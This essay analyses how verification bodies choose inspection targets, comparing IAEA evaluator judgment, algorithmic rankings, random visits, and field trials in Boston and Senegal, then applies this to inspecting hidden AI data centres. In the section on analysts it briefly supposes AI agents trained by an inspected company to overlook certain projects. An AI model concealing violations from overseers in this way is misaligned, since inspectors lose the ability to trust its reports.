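Evaluation groups now estimate how long each path to weapons material would take, using a model undeclared facility with standard processing times. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, and the European Commission helped define the model. Russia's participation suggests that a state can dislike an evaluator's discretion and still help write the rules that constrain it. Paths of two years or less count as near term, those between two and five years as medium term, and longer ones as long term. Short paths and paths involving sensitive material receive higher detection goals. The group then selects inspections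 and other activities to meet those goals.

The agency had applied the new method to 45 states by June 2025. For almost all of them, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell. The secretariat reports that the results are consistent and reproducible, and that the method lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination".

Reproducible results are an improvement if the worry is that two evaluators would treat the same state differently, but they don't prove that the allocation is right. If the model facility's standard times are too long, every group will underestimate the danger of a quick path in the same way, and comparing groups won't reveal the error. The small change in the number of inspections is weak evidence too, because the department also had to stay within its existing resources.

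The cut-off points are also matters of judgment. A path that takes 23 months is near term and one that takes 25 months is medium term, although nobody can estimate the duration of a secret project to within two months. If the detection goals follow these categories closely, a small difference in an estimate could noticeably change how often inspectors visit. Evaluators working without categories would be just as uncertain, but they could treat two states with such similar estimates almost identically.

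### What automated ranking would change

None of this requires machine learning. A ranking model would go further by scoring facilities or states and proposing an order for visits. If it used only the six permitted factors and weighted them the same everywhere, it would address the old complaint about inconsistent evaluators. It would also leave a record, so a reviewer could see when an evaluation group departed from the ranking and ask why.

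But someone has to choose what the model predicts. The agency has far too few confirmed cases of diversion to train a model on. A developer might instead use past anomalies, such as late reports, broken seals and measurements that don't agree. Most of these have innocent causes, and inspectors find more of them where they look more often. A model trained on them would partly learn where inspectors used to go and which states keep poor records. The agency could then send more inspectors to those states, where they would find more anomalies and so appear to confirm the model's ranking. NET-VISA's training on the test-ban centre's bulletins is circular in a similar but milder way.

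A trained model's rankings may also reflect factors outside the list of six. If states on poor terms with the agency's main funders tend to issue visas late, a model given data on visa delays could rank those states higher, even though nobody gave it their political alignment or intended that effect. An evaluator can be biased in the same way, but a model's bias affects every state it scores, rather than only the states assigned to one group.

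Whether automation makes decisions less subjective thus depends on when people can examine the judgment in them. A reviewer can question an evaluation group's reasons for one state at a time, but a model's developers make the important decisions earlier, when they choose the data, the target and the weights. Reviewers who see only the final ranking would miss those decisions. The secretariat informally consulted 25 members of the Board about its new procedure, and a ranking model would need at least as much explanation.

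If the model were published in full, states could check that it treated them fairly, but an evader could also use it to work out how to score low. A compromise would be to publish the factors and the rules for reviewing the model while keeping the exact weights secret. Independent testers could run the model on pairs of invented states that differ only in region or alliance, and report whether the ranking changed.

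Before building any such model, the department could measure how subjective its present choices are. Each year the head of safeguards appoints teams to review the evaluations of selected states. A team could draw up its own list of visits from the same file before reading the original group's plan. If the two lists largely match, automation has little inconsistency to remove. Large differences would show the department where it most needs clearer rules or a better explanation.

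### Why some visits should be unpredictable

Ranking suits some inspections much better than others. An ordinary inspection can work even when the operator knows the date, because inspectors count and measure material that should be there, and an operator who has removed it can't easily put it back. The IAEA (2025) said it would continue to give Iran advance notice of inspections at facilities that the military attacks had not affected. Surprise matters more when the operator could stop a forbidden activity and clean up before the inspectors come, such as after briefly running an enrichment plant to produce uranium enriched above the declared level.

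For this reason the agency carries out some inspections at short notice and others with no notice. At the end of 2013, it had short-notice random inspection schemes at 46 facilities in 13 states, and arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states.

Some facilities combine these visits with "mailbox" declarations. The operator regularly submits time-stamped electronic records of its work, which it can't withdraw. The agency then checks some at random, so an operator who falsifies a record can't know in advance whether inspectors will check it and find the discrepancy.

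This invented example shows what happens if inspectors choose facilities by a model's ranking instead of at random. A state has ten similar facilities, and inspectors can visit two a month. The state misuses one facility, which the model ranks near the bottom every month. Each visit there has a 50% chance of exposing the misuse.

| How the agency chooses the two facilities | Chance of a visit in any month | Chance of at least one visit in a year | Chance of exposing the misuse within a year |
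|---|---|---|---|
| Both at random | 20% | 93% | 72% |
| One by rank, one at random from the other nine | 11% | 76% | 50% |
| Both by rank | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the ranking is good, the last row's method is best against a careless violator, whose facility would rank first and be visited every month. It is useless against a state that has worked out the ranking. The middle row's method gives up some of the chance of exposing misuse by such a state in return for a guaranteed monthly visit to the top-ranked facility. The agency could also use the ranking to weight a random selection, so that a high-ranked facility is three times as likely to be chosen as a low-ranked one but every facility has some chance of a visit.

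Inspectors can undermine a random draw of sites by overriding its result. An inspector who has just spent a week at a remote site may feel that returning would be a waste, and pick another. If inspectors replace that site half the times it is drawn, its monthly chance of a visit falls from 20% to 10%, and its chance over a year from 93% to 72%. An observant state would soon learn which site to use for violations. Evaluators should therefore apply their judgment before the draw, when they set the odds. After the draw, they should change the result only for reasons such as danger to inspectors, and should then record the reason and make up the missed visit on another unannounced date.

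Visits prompted by specific information, such as a credible report of a secret workshop, should not be left to chance. The agency usually gives up surprise in these cases anyway by approaching the state first. Because such visits depend on the quality of the evidence, the inspector should see the original image or document, its date, and any innocent explanations that analysts have considered, not just a score.

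Under an additional protocol, inspectors can also use complementary access to visit places beyond the usual inspection points. They may do this to resolve a particular question. The agency also plans a general level of complementary access in advance, as part of its search for undeclared activities. Random selection again has a role here, because if every such visit followed a software flag, a state that avoided being flagged could expect none.

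The department would benefit from recording which of its visits came from the schedule, from a random draw or from specific information. Random visits would then also provide a baseline, because only they show how often inspectors find problems at places nobody suspected. If prompted visits turned up problems no more often than random ones, the flags behind them would be adding very little. The comparison would be slow, since serious violations are rare, but the department could count smaller discrepancies in records and measurements in the meantime.

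## Field trials of algorithms that choose inspection targets

International verification bodies haven't tested whether an algorithm would choose better places to visit than their staff do, but some domestic agencies have. In Boston, the restaurants that algorithms chose had far more hygiene violations than the ones inspectors chose. In Senegal, the tax audits that an algorithm chose uncovered about half as much evasion as the ones inspectors chose. In both places, inspectors were less likely to carry out the visits or audits an algorithm chose than those they chose themselves.

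### Restaurant inspections in Boston

Boston's 20 to 30 health inspectors had to visit every restaurant in their ward at least twice a year but had time to reach only 40% of them. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes an eight-week trial in early 2016 that compared three ways for the city to choose which restaurants to inspect first.

Inspectors ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. A simple rule ranked each ward's restaurants by their average number of violations in past inspections. A complex model also used Yelp reviews and details such as price range and opening hours. This model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it was one of the winners of a public competition that more than 700 people had signed up for.

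The city gave each inspector a randomly ordered list that mixed the top restaurants from each ranking, and asked inspectors to work down their lists. The inspectors knew that the city's data team had added restaurants to their own choices, but the city didn't tell them that algorithms had picked the additions. They could skip any restaurant, and had to skip most, because the lists named 1,042 restaurants and they managed to inspect 361.

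The main comparison covers the 674 restaurants that appeared in the top 20 of at least one ranking. Inspectors visited 280 of them. Each violation counted for one, two or five points, depending on how dangerous it was.

| Whose top 20 the restaurant was in | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple rule's only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
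| Complex model's only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Two or three of them | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

Inspectors visited their own choices twice as often as the algorithms' choices, but the algorithms' choices had over 70% more violation points than the inspectors' did. The gap shrinks to about 55% when the comparison includes all 361 inspected restaurants. The city had asked inspectors to rank restaurants in the order they planned to visit them, so the ranking was not purely a forecast of risk and may also reflect convenience.

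The complex model, developed with Yelp data and a competition, showed no visible gain over the simple rule, an average that can be calculated in a spreadsheet. The difference was 0.15 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.8 to 4.1, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable advantage for either.

### What Boston's overrides cost

The table allows a rough estimate of how many points the inspectors missed through their choice of restaurants. They found about 9.2 points per visit over 280 visits. If they had worked down the randomly ordered lists, they would have visited each group in proportion to its size and found about 10.3 points per visit, or 12% more. If they had visited only restaurants that at least one algorithm had ranked, they would have found about 13.0, or 41% more. Both estimates assume that, within each group, the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as the ones they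 visited.

Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, the published version of the study, conclude that inspectors overrode recommendations partly to consider other objectives, but without improving outcomes. Inspectors most often cited distance, but a restaurant recommended by the algorithms was often closer than the one they visited next. The restaurants they chose had gone slightly longer since their last inspection (181 days, against 165 for the simple rule and 153 for the complex model), but this difference could be due to chance. The inspectors also did not target more serious violations or more popular restaurants.

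Inspectors might also have known things about restaurants that the city's records didn't show. If so, the restaurants they ranked highly should have been dirtier than others with similar records. Among restaurants in both algorithms' top 20s, those also in the inspectors' top 20 averaged 15.8 points and the rest averaged 14.9, a difference of 0.9 points, though these groups are small.

The overrides fit the definition of algorithm aversion, but a dislike of machines probably didn't cause them, since the city had avoided mentioning algorithms. Glaeser and colleagues suspect that inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb. The restaurants inspectors favoured had been in business for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 for the simple rule's choices and 1.7 for the complex model's.

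Other cities have had similar trouble. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used them. Boston kept exploring targeting for a few years and then went back to its old system.

More accurate targeting can also cause harms that a count of violations leaves out. An earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), found that the algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. A treaty body whose model kept picking one group of states would face the same complaint of discrimination that Russia and others made about the IAEA's evaluators, even if the model was accurate.

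### Tax audits in Senegal

Until 2017, Senegal's tax inspectors chose all the firms they audited. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes how the tax administration then used a risk score to choose some of them. The score combined ten indicators. Four measured discrepancies, such as a firm declaring less turnover than its customs records and government contracts imply, and six measured anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. The researchers gave discrepancies more weight because an odd profit margin may just mean bad management. They added up the results for the past four years.

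For full audits, in which a team examines a firm on its premises, inspectors chose half the firms and the other half were selected by score. For desk audits, which one inspector carries out from the office, the researchers drew 10 to 20% of the firms at random, and the rest were split equally between inspectors' choices and selection by score. A committee removed some firms, such as those recently audited.

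Inspectors' spreadsheets marked the cases from outside the usual process as "New methods". Inspectors therefore knew that neither they nor their superiors had chosen these cases, but couldn't tell high-scoring firms from randomly selected ones. The administration asked them to work through all their cases in a set order, but couldn't enforce this. Pay and career incentives stayed the same.

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results. The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those the inspectors chose, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption.

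Earlier reports of the trial give other figures. The 2022 draft used partial data and found no significant difference in the amounts that inspectors demanded from firms. The first abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas and colleagues, gave "89% less" evasion instead of 47%. This looks like a wording error, because if the inspectors' audits detect 89% more evasion than the algorithm's, the algorithm's detect 47% less than the inspectors'. In a World Bank check with the same title, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the study's code and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper.

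Audits that never happened may explain some of the 47%. Suppose inspectors carried out 60% of the audits they chose themselves and 43% of those the algorithm chose, and each missing audit counts as detecting nothing. The missing audits alone would then reduce detected evasion by 28%. Each completed audit of an algorithm-chosen case would have to detect 26% less, on average, to account for the rest. The 60% is invented, but the example shows that an agency can't judge a targeting rule by total results if its staff don't carry out the audits the rule selects.

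An earlier summary by Brockmeyer reported that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less manpower, but they could still have found less evasion per hour of work. An audit that takes 20% less work and finds 47% less evasion finds about a third less per hour.

The lack of any effect on corruption is disappointing, because one argument for algorithms is that they stop officials from choosing which firms to extort or spare. A likely explanation is that the same inspectors still carried out the audits, so a firm could bribe them after it was selected, whether an algorithm or an official had selected it.

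### Why the results differ

Boston's algorithms had better data than Senegal's risk score. The competition's dataset held more than 30,000 past inspections over about nine years, and a kitchen with many violations last year is likely to have some this year. Senegal had few digitised audit results, so the researchers chose the score's weights by judgment. Much of their data also came from the declarations of the firms under suspicion. Independent records, such as customs data, existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the 2022 draft, audits chosen by the score were more likely to uncover evasion than those chosen by inspectors where such records existed, and less likely where they didn't. The data are preliminary, but the pattern makes sense because a false declaration is hard to recognise without other records to check it against.

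Bachas and colleagues estimate that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately, and an early random-forest model predicted past evasion about as well as the hand-built indicators did. Neither trial therefore gives an agency much reason to start with a complex model.

Private knowledge probably mattered more in Senegal than in Boston. Senegal's tax inspectors specialise by economic sector or area, and may know that a firm that seems quiet has a busy warehouse. Boston moves its inspectors to a new ward every two years to keep them from getting too close to owners, which also limits what they learn. Bachas (2018), in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, points out that giving inspectors the discretion to use such knowledge also allows misjudgment, bias and corruption.

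The two trials also measured success differently. In Senegal, the firms inspectors chose had declared about 53% more turnover than the firms selected using the score, in which low declared turnover counted as a warning sign. When a large firm and a small firm hide the same share of their tax, the large firm owes more money. The inspectors' lead might have been smaller if the tax administration had wanted to find the most evaders instead of the most money.

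The effect of inspectors' effort is harder to separate from how well the targets were chosen. A restaurant inspector works through a sanitary code, but a full tax audit can last up to 12 months, and an inspector who expects to find nothing can stop early. Inspectors also have an idea of what a firm is hiding when they choose it themselves, but they get only a name when it is chosen by score. The researchers partly tested whether this missing information mattered by giving inspectors the firm's main risk flags or its combined data for some desk audits. In the 2022 results, the added information made inspectors more likely to start an audit but didn't help them find more evasion.

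The random cases offer a better way to separate the score's effect from the effect of inspectors' effort. Inspectors couldn't tell random cases from cases selected by score, so they had no reason to try harder on either. The difference in results between the two groups therefore measures what the score adds when effort is equal. Any agency that repeats the experiment should also hide how each case was selected.

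### Violations that nobody looked for

Agencies learn about violations only at places that someone inspected. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Past choices about where to inspect therefore affect both what a model learns and how well it appears to work.

In the invented example below, two kinds of plant have the same rate of violations. Inspectors visit older plants on a fixed schedule and newer plants only after a tip, and they catch every violator they visit.

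| | Older plants | Newer plants |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 100 | 100 |
| Plants with a violation | 10 | 10 |
| Inspections | 50, by schedule | 10, after tips |
| Violations found | 5 | 5 |
| Share of inspections that found one | 10% | 50% |

A model trained on these results would rate newer plants five times as risky, because its data don't include the inspectors' tips. If inspectors then visited 50 newer plants on the model's advice, they could expect to find five violations, not 25. Better tips would have made the records even more misleading.

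Testing a model on old records has the same weakness, because the records can't show whether it was right to recommend places that nobody visited. Similarly, the test-ban centre's bulletins can't show which events both its software and its analysts missed. *Crowdsourcing City Government*, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, found that the algorithms from Boston's competition were reasonably accurate on later inspections, but this could be tested only at restaurants that inspectors had visited. Senegal's estimate of what machine learning would have gained has a similar limit, because researchers know how much a firm evaded only if it was audited.

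A field trial avoids this problem by sending people to the algorithm's choices, but the problem returns when inspectors override those choices. Boston's inspectors visited fewer than 30% of the restaurants that only one algorithm had ranked. They may have recognised the dirty ones and skipped the clean ones, which would make the algorithms look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues checked that the inspected restaurants ranked about equally high on each algorithm's list. This is weak reassurance, because a restaurant's position within the top 20 had little to do with how many violations inspectors found.

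A stronger argument is that the algorithms' lead over the inspectors would disappear only if the skipped restaurants were much cleaner than the visited ones. The skipped restaurants would have to average about 5 points, less than half of what inspectors found at the ones they visited. For that to happen, inspectors would have to be very good at identifying dirty restaurants on other people's lists but poor at it when making their own.

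Recorded violations also depend on the person who records them. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes research by Ibanez and Toffel in which inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each additional visit in a day. A restaurant at the end of an inspector's usual route would look cleaner than it is, and a model trained on past citations would rank it too low. Boston's simple rule limited one version of this problem by ranking restaurants only against others in the same ward, so a strict inspector couldn't push one ward's restaurants above another's.

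Random inspections are the most direct way to keep inspectors' earlier preferences from distorting the results. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, train their models on years in which Pakistan assigned income tax audits completely at random. They also estimate how an audit affects the taxes a person pays in later years, which matters because an audit that finds nothing can still be useful if it deters cheating. The Boston and Senegal studies did not measure this effect.

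Random visits take time that inspectors could spend on more likely targets. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), on US tax audits, treats detecting unpaid tax and estimating compliance among all taxpayers as goals that can conflict. An agency that pursues only detection can end up looking far from where the problem is without noticing. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found a mismatch between where the US tax service directed its audits and where people underpaid.

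*Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared property valuations in Dakar, some made by tax officials and some by an algorithm, against a benchmark that didn't rely on the officials' own findings. The algorithm came closer, and the researchers attribute the gap to the officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners. So even within Senegal, officials don't always know more than an algorithm. A building's value depends largely on features visible from outside, whereas a firm can hide its income.

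### When either result would apply to treaty inspections

Boston's result would carry over to inspections where the agency has many comparable records, problems tend to recur at the same places, and the recorded problems are the ones that matter. The IAEA may come close to meeting these conditions for errors in accounting records at declared nuclear facilities. A simple average of past discrepancies might well predict these errors better than an inspector's hunch.

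A rule that averages past inspection results would not carry over to secret weapons work, because an undiscovered site has no inspection history. States can also adapt to the rule. A restaurant that wants a low score has to keep a clean kitchen, which is what the city wants, but a state can keep perfect books at its declared plants while it enriches uranium somewhere else.

The search for undeclared nuclear activity has more in common with the Senegal trial. Much of the information comes from the party under suspicion, independent records are patchy, and experienced staff may notice things that no database contains. But Senegal's inspectors had gained their experience by catching evaders, and they learned something from each audit about whether their suspicions were sound. Senegal's result would apply to nuclear inspectors only if their private knowledge is as good, and nobody knows whether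 it is because they almost never see a confirmed diversion.

Inspectors' reluctance to inspect targets chosen by others might matter less in treaty work, because IAEA inspectors already carry out visits that evaluation groups plan. The evaluators are the ones to watch for overrides, since they could formally accept a model's ranking and then find reasons to postpone its less familiar suggestions.

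A verification body could make the ranking binding, but that carries the opposite risk. *Routinized Deference* (2025) compared US child protection agencies before and after some of them adopted screening scores. The number of investigations did not rise, and the share that confirmed abuse or neglect fell substantially. The paper attributes this to staff deferring to the score under time pressure. Agencies chose whether to adopt a score, so other differences between them may have contributed.

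A safer course is to allow overrides and measure their effect. The body could send inspectors to a random sample of the places that evaluators had removed from the model's list. If inspectors found as many problems per visit there as at the places evaluators chose instead, the overrides would be adding nothing. Boston could not make this comparison because nobody went back to the restaurants that its inspectors had skipped.

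Such a trial could give a clear answer only if the problem is common enough. Suppose inspectors' choices turn up a discrepancy in 10% of visits and the model's choices in 15%, a gain about as large as Boston's. A trial would need about 680 visits for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, so it could complete the trial within a year. If the rates were instead 1 and 1.5 in 1,000, the trial would need about 78,000 visits for each method, which is more than 50 years of the agency's work. By counting what inspectors find, a treaty body can therefore test whether an algorithm is better at predicting untidy records, but serious violations are too rare to test this way.

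## Who would turn a flag into an inspection under an AI agreement

No treaty yet lets inspectors into AI data centres, so rules for sending them exist only in proposals. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) observes that such proposals often mix two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA safeguards cover civilian programmes inside a state, whereas arms control treaties let states check each other under negotiated procedures. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 31 agreements, and in the two-party treaties among them, the parties' own inspectors run 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms. An AI agreement between the United States and China could follow either model, so an agency's staff or a rival government might choose which sites to inspect.

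These choices would probably matter most in an agreement's first years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready.

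### Signals of a hidden data centre

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed. States would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and accept continuous monitoring of it. Flags would therefore matter most for undeclared clusters.

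To find clusters of chips, Scher and colleagues would combine satellite images, electricity data, chip makers' sales records, interviews and tips from insiders. They rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100s or more and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, but don't list them as a method for clusters of 100. Yet a run on 1,000 H100s at full speed would reach the banned level in about 12 days. Inspectors who visited once a year would almost never catch such a run in progress, so they would have to find the chips or evidence of what the chips had done.

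Electricity data have a similar gap. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. That would stand out in a supposedly empty warehouse, but it would add only 3.5% to the load of a factory that already uses 200 megawatts. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. Nobody would then have to judge which smelters looked suspicious.

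*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement and relies more on measurements at known data centres. At these sites, a flag might mean that a declared job ran too slowly, or that the chips used more power than the job needed. Measurements of speed and power both have margins of error, so someone must decide how large a discrepancy justifies a closer look.

### Who could order a visit, and who could block it

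Under the draft treaty, "credible information about dangerous AI activities" could lead to a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site. Neither the article on these inspections nor the draft's list of definitions explains what makes information credible. Any member state could request an inspection, and so could the treaty's Executive Council, using its technical staff's analysis. The host country would have 24 hours to grant access, while other members could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

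The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As written, either could veto an inspection on its own territory, which no single state could do under the test-ban treaty. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve every declared training run above 10²² operations. A disagreement between the two countries would therefore stop a declared run, but it would also stop the inspection of a suspected hidden one.

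*Article X*, another version of the draft's inspection rules, requires only a majority of the council. This would change nothing in a council of two, but in a council of five, three members could outvote the suspected country and an ally. Both versions let the inspected country reject individual inspectors, so it could delay an inspection even if it couldn't veto it.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes giving governments less control over decisions to inspect. It argues that states have failed to invoke challenge inspections when a violator had a powerful patron. Under the proposal, an AI inspectorate would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a visit. States could also request inspections, and the largest facilities would get routine ones.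 The paper does not specify how sensitive the automatic triggers should be.

A country could still refuse an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation does. This deters stalling, but after a false alarm an innocent country would have to expose a sensitive site or be found in violation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, recalls a similar danger in nuclear test-ban inspections, which offered opportunities for espionage as well as assurance. In 1963, Washington and Moscow disagreed over the number of inspections, which in Daley's account reflected political judgments about acceptable uncertainty. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

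AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing US and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, so that no flag would be needed to trigger an inspection there. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, code and computing logs. To find hidden projects, the two governments would compare chip makers' production and sales records with declared computing power, then check satellite and electricity data as an extra precaution. If either country withdrew access, the other could resort to export controls or sabotage.

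### What the proposals ask of analysts

These proposals are much more specific about sensors and access than about the people who would interpret the results. Scher and colleagues assign analysis to an Information Consolidation division, but the article on its work doesn't specify the order of review. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could have AI agents search company records and pass on possible violations. Inspectors would then see what the agents selected and might rarely open the rest, much as Sandia's participants often missed targets that the software hadn't marked. The agents might also belong to the company under inspection, which could train them to overlook certain projects.

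The draft treaty also requires its technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering. The Chinese government would therefore see an analyst's first doubts about a site in China, perhaps before the council had discussed a visit. Governments might withhold their best tips because those would be shared too. This would be a serious loss because, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

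Recruiting qualified people would also be hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If an inspectorate can't hire people who can recognise a banned training run without software, its staff will struggle to notice when the software is wrong.

Comparable proposals for other weapons give people different roles. The Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends AI for off-site checks on biological research, but as a support tool, not "an automated arbiter". For US and Russian nuclear weapons, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes remote sensing in place of visits. A country could uncover a missile's re-entry vehicles as a satellite passed. Analysts could count them but couldn't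 tell warheads from decoys, so the count would give only an upper limit on the number of warheads. Nobody would go to the site to correct an analyst's mistake.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' profile *Sara Al-Sayed* describes research on machine learning and satellite data for arms control, including how biased training data could affect interpretation. Under an AI agreement, a detector trained mostly on American data centres might miss Chinese ones built differently. It might also wrongly flag unfamiliar Chinese factories, and China could then fairly complain of unequal treatment.

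### Four rules for choosing visits

Under an automatic rule, any flag above a set threshold requires an inspection, so no government has to accuse another and no official can quietly drop a flag. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, includes automatic triggers in its score of how intensive a treaty's verification is. But automatic triggers can still send inspectors to the wrong places. Suppose an inspectorate watches 1,000 sites and can make 50 visits a year. If its software wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, those false flags would use up all 50 visits. A violator could also raise power use at harmless sites to keep inspectors busy. The rule applies equally to every state, but an inspected state can't tell from the software's score alone what looked wrong.

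The inspectorate could instead let a model rank the sites and leave the choice to inspectors. The number of visits would then always fit the budget, and inspectors could use knowledge the model lacks, as Senegal's tax inspectors seem to have done. They could also make the list worse, as Boston's restaurant inspectors did. Like nuclear inspectors, new AI inspectors would have few confirmed violations to learn from. An inspected state could ask a named person why it was chosen, but might suspect that the stated reasons hid political ones.

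Asking analysts to judge each site before they see the flag protects them from the software's mistakes. This would be feasible for a fixed list of sites but impossible for a search of a whole country. At four hours per site, 1,000 sites would take 4,000 hours a year, or the work of two or three people. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the software's advice often rejected good advice, so a second analyst should settle disagreements between the first analyst and the software. Judging first also gives the agency a good answer to a state that blames the software, because a person recorded the concern before seeing the flag. That answer is harder to give if the concern came from another government's secret intelligence.

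Finally, the inspectorate could choose some visits at random or let inspectors choose them. Random visits imply no accusation and leave no site completely safe from inspection. But they expose innocent companies' secrets without any evidence against those companies, and they wouldn't qualify as challenge inspections under the draft treaty, which requires credible information for those. Inspectors can use the visits they choose to follow up suspicions that no model captures, but these visits are the hardest to defend as fair, so the agreement might limit how many each country can receive.

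An inspectorate could combine these rules. Automatic visits make most sense for discrepancies that are easy to define and hard to fake, such as a large batch of chips missing from the site its owner declared. Analysts could judge vaguer signals, such as an unusual roof or cooling system, before seeing the model's score.

### Fifty visits among 1,000 sites

Suppose one of the 1,000 sites hides a banned data centre, and its owner has found a way to make the model rank it near the bottom every year. If all 50 visits follow the ranking, inspectors never go there. If 40 visits follow the ranking and 10 are chosen at random from the other 960 sites, the probability of a visit is 10/960, about 1% a year. The table shows how this changes if inspectors choose the ten sites better than chance, or if they can narrow the list. The ten-year figures assume an independent choice every year.

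| How inspectors choose the last ten sites | Chance of visiting the hidden site in a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| By rank | 0% | 0% |
| At random among 960 | 1% | 10% |
| By judgment three times better than chance | 3% | 27% |
| By judgment ten times better than chance | 10% | 67% |
| At random among 100 sites that could power such a data centre | 10% | 65% |

The ten-year figures for judgment are probably too high, because inspectors who overlook a site this year may overlook it next year for the same reason, whereas each random draw is independent of the last.

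The approach in the last row works almost as well as very good judgment, without requiring any. It depends on excluding sites for a reason the violator can't get around, such as a grid connection too small for the chips. Satellite images can show large transmission lines, but the inspectorate would also have to rule out on-site generators. If the inspectorate wrongly excluded the hidden site, the chance would fall back to zero.

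Inspectors who drop their visits to the ten sites ranked 41st to 50th may miss violations. If each of those sites has a 2% chance of hiding a violation, and every visit to a violator exposes it, the ten visits would find 0.2 violations a year on average, or one every five years. Ten random visits would find the hidden data centre about 0.01 times a year. Inspectors would have to choose sites about 19 times better than chance to find as many violations as the ranked visits.

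Random visits would therefore find fewer violations than following the ranking, unless the ranking is nearly useless below 40th place. The break-even point is a violation rate of about one in 1,000 at those sites. Random visits could still be justified because they directly check for violations the model misses, and a hidden data centre built to defeat the model may be far more dangerous than an ordinary violation. It takes many visits to learn much this way, though. If ten random visits find nothing, the inspectorate can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about a quarter of the 960 sites have violations. After 100 clean visits, the limit is about 3%, or 28 sites.

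Sampling chips could work much better than sampling sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Suppose a country has a million chips on record and has secretly moved 10,000 of them to the hidden site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one is among the 10,000. The owner then has to explain where that chip is, no matter how harmless the ranking model rates the site.

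This works only for chips in the records, and only if owners can't show a substitute. The same proposal mentions hard-to-copy identifiers. Older chips are a bigger problem, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Some missing chips will have broken or been lost, so a person would still have to judge the owner's explanation.

### Records for auditing people's judgment

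An inspectorate can't tell whether its analysts improve on the software unless it records what they thought before and after seeing the flag. An analyst could enter most of this information in a few minutes.

| Record | When staff make it | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment, with confidence and the evidence used | Before the flag appears; the system then locks the entry | What the analyst would have concluded alone |
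| The flag as shown, with score, threshold, software version and date of the data | When the analyst opens it | Whether the data were old or the software had changed |
| Any change of mind, including a change in confidence alone | Straight after seeing the flag | How often analysts give way to right and wrong flags |
| Reason for changing, or for overriding the flag | At the same time | Whether the analyst noticed new evidence or simply trusted the software |
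| Why the site was on the visit list: rank, random draw, a state's request or an inspector's choice | Before the visit | Which method finds the most violations per visit |
| Sites that someone removed from the list, with name and reason | When they remove it | Whether overrides protect particular places or countries |
| What inspectors found, including nothing | After the visit | Whether the first assessment or the flag was closer to the truth |

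Suppose analysts reverse their first assessment of 60 sites in a year after software flags them, and inspectors later visit 20 of those sites. If the flag was right at ten and the first assessment was right at the other ten, deferring to the software made the analysts no more accurate at the sites visited. The flags could have been right more or less often at the 40 unvisited sites, so the inspectorate should choose some of the 20 at random.

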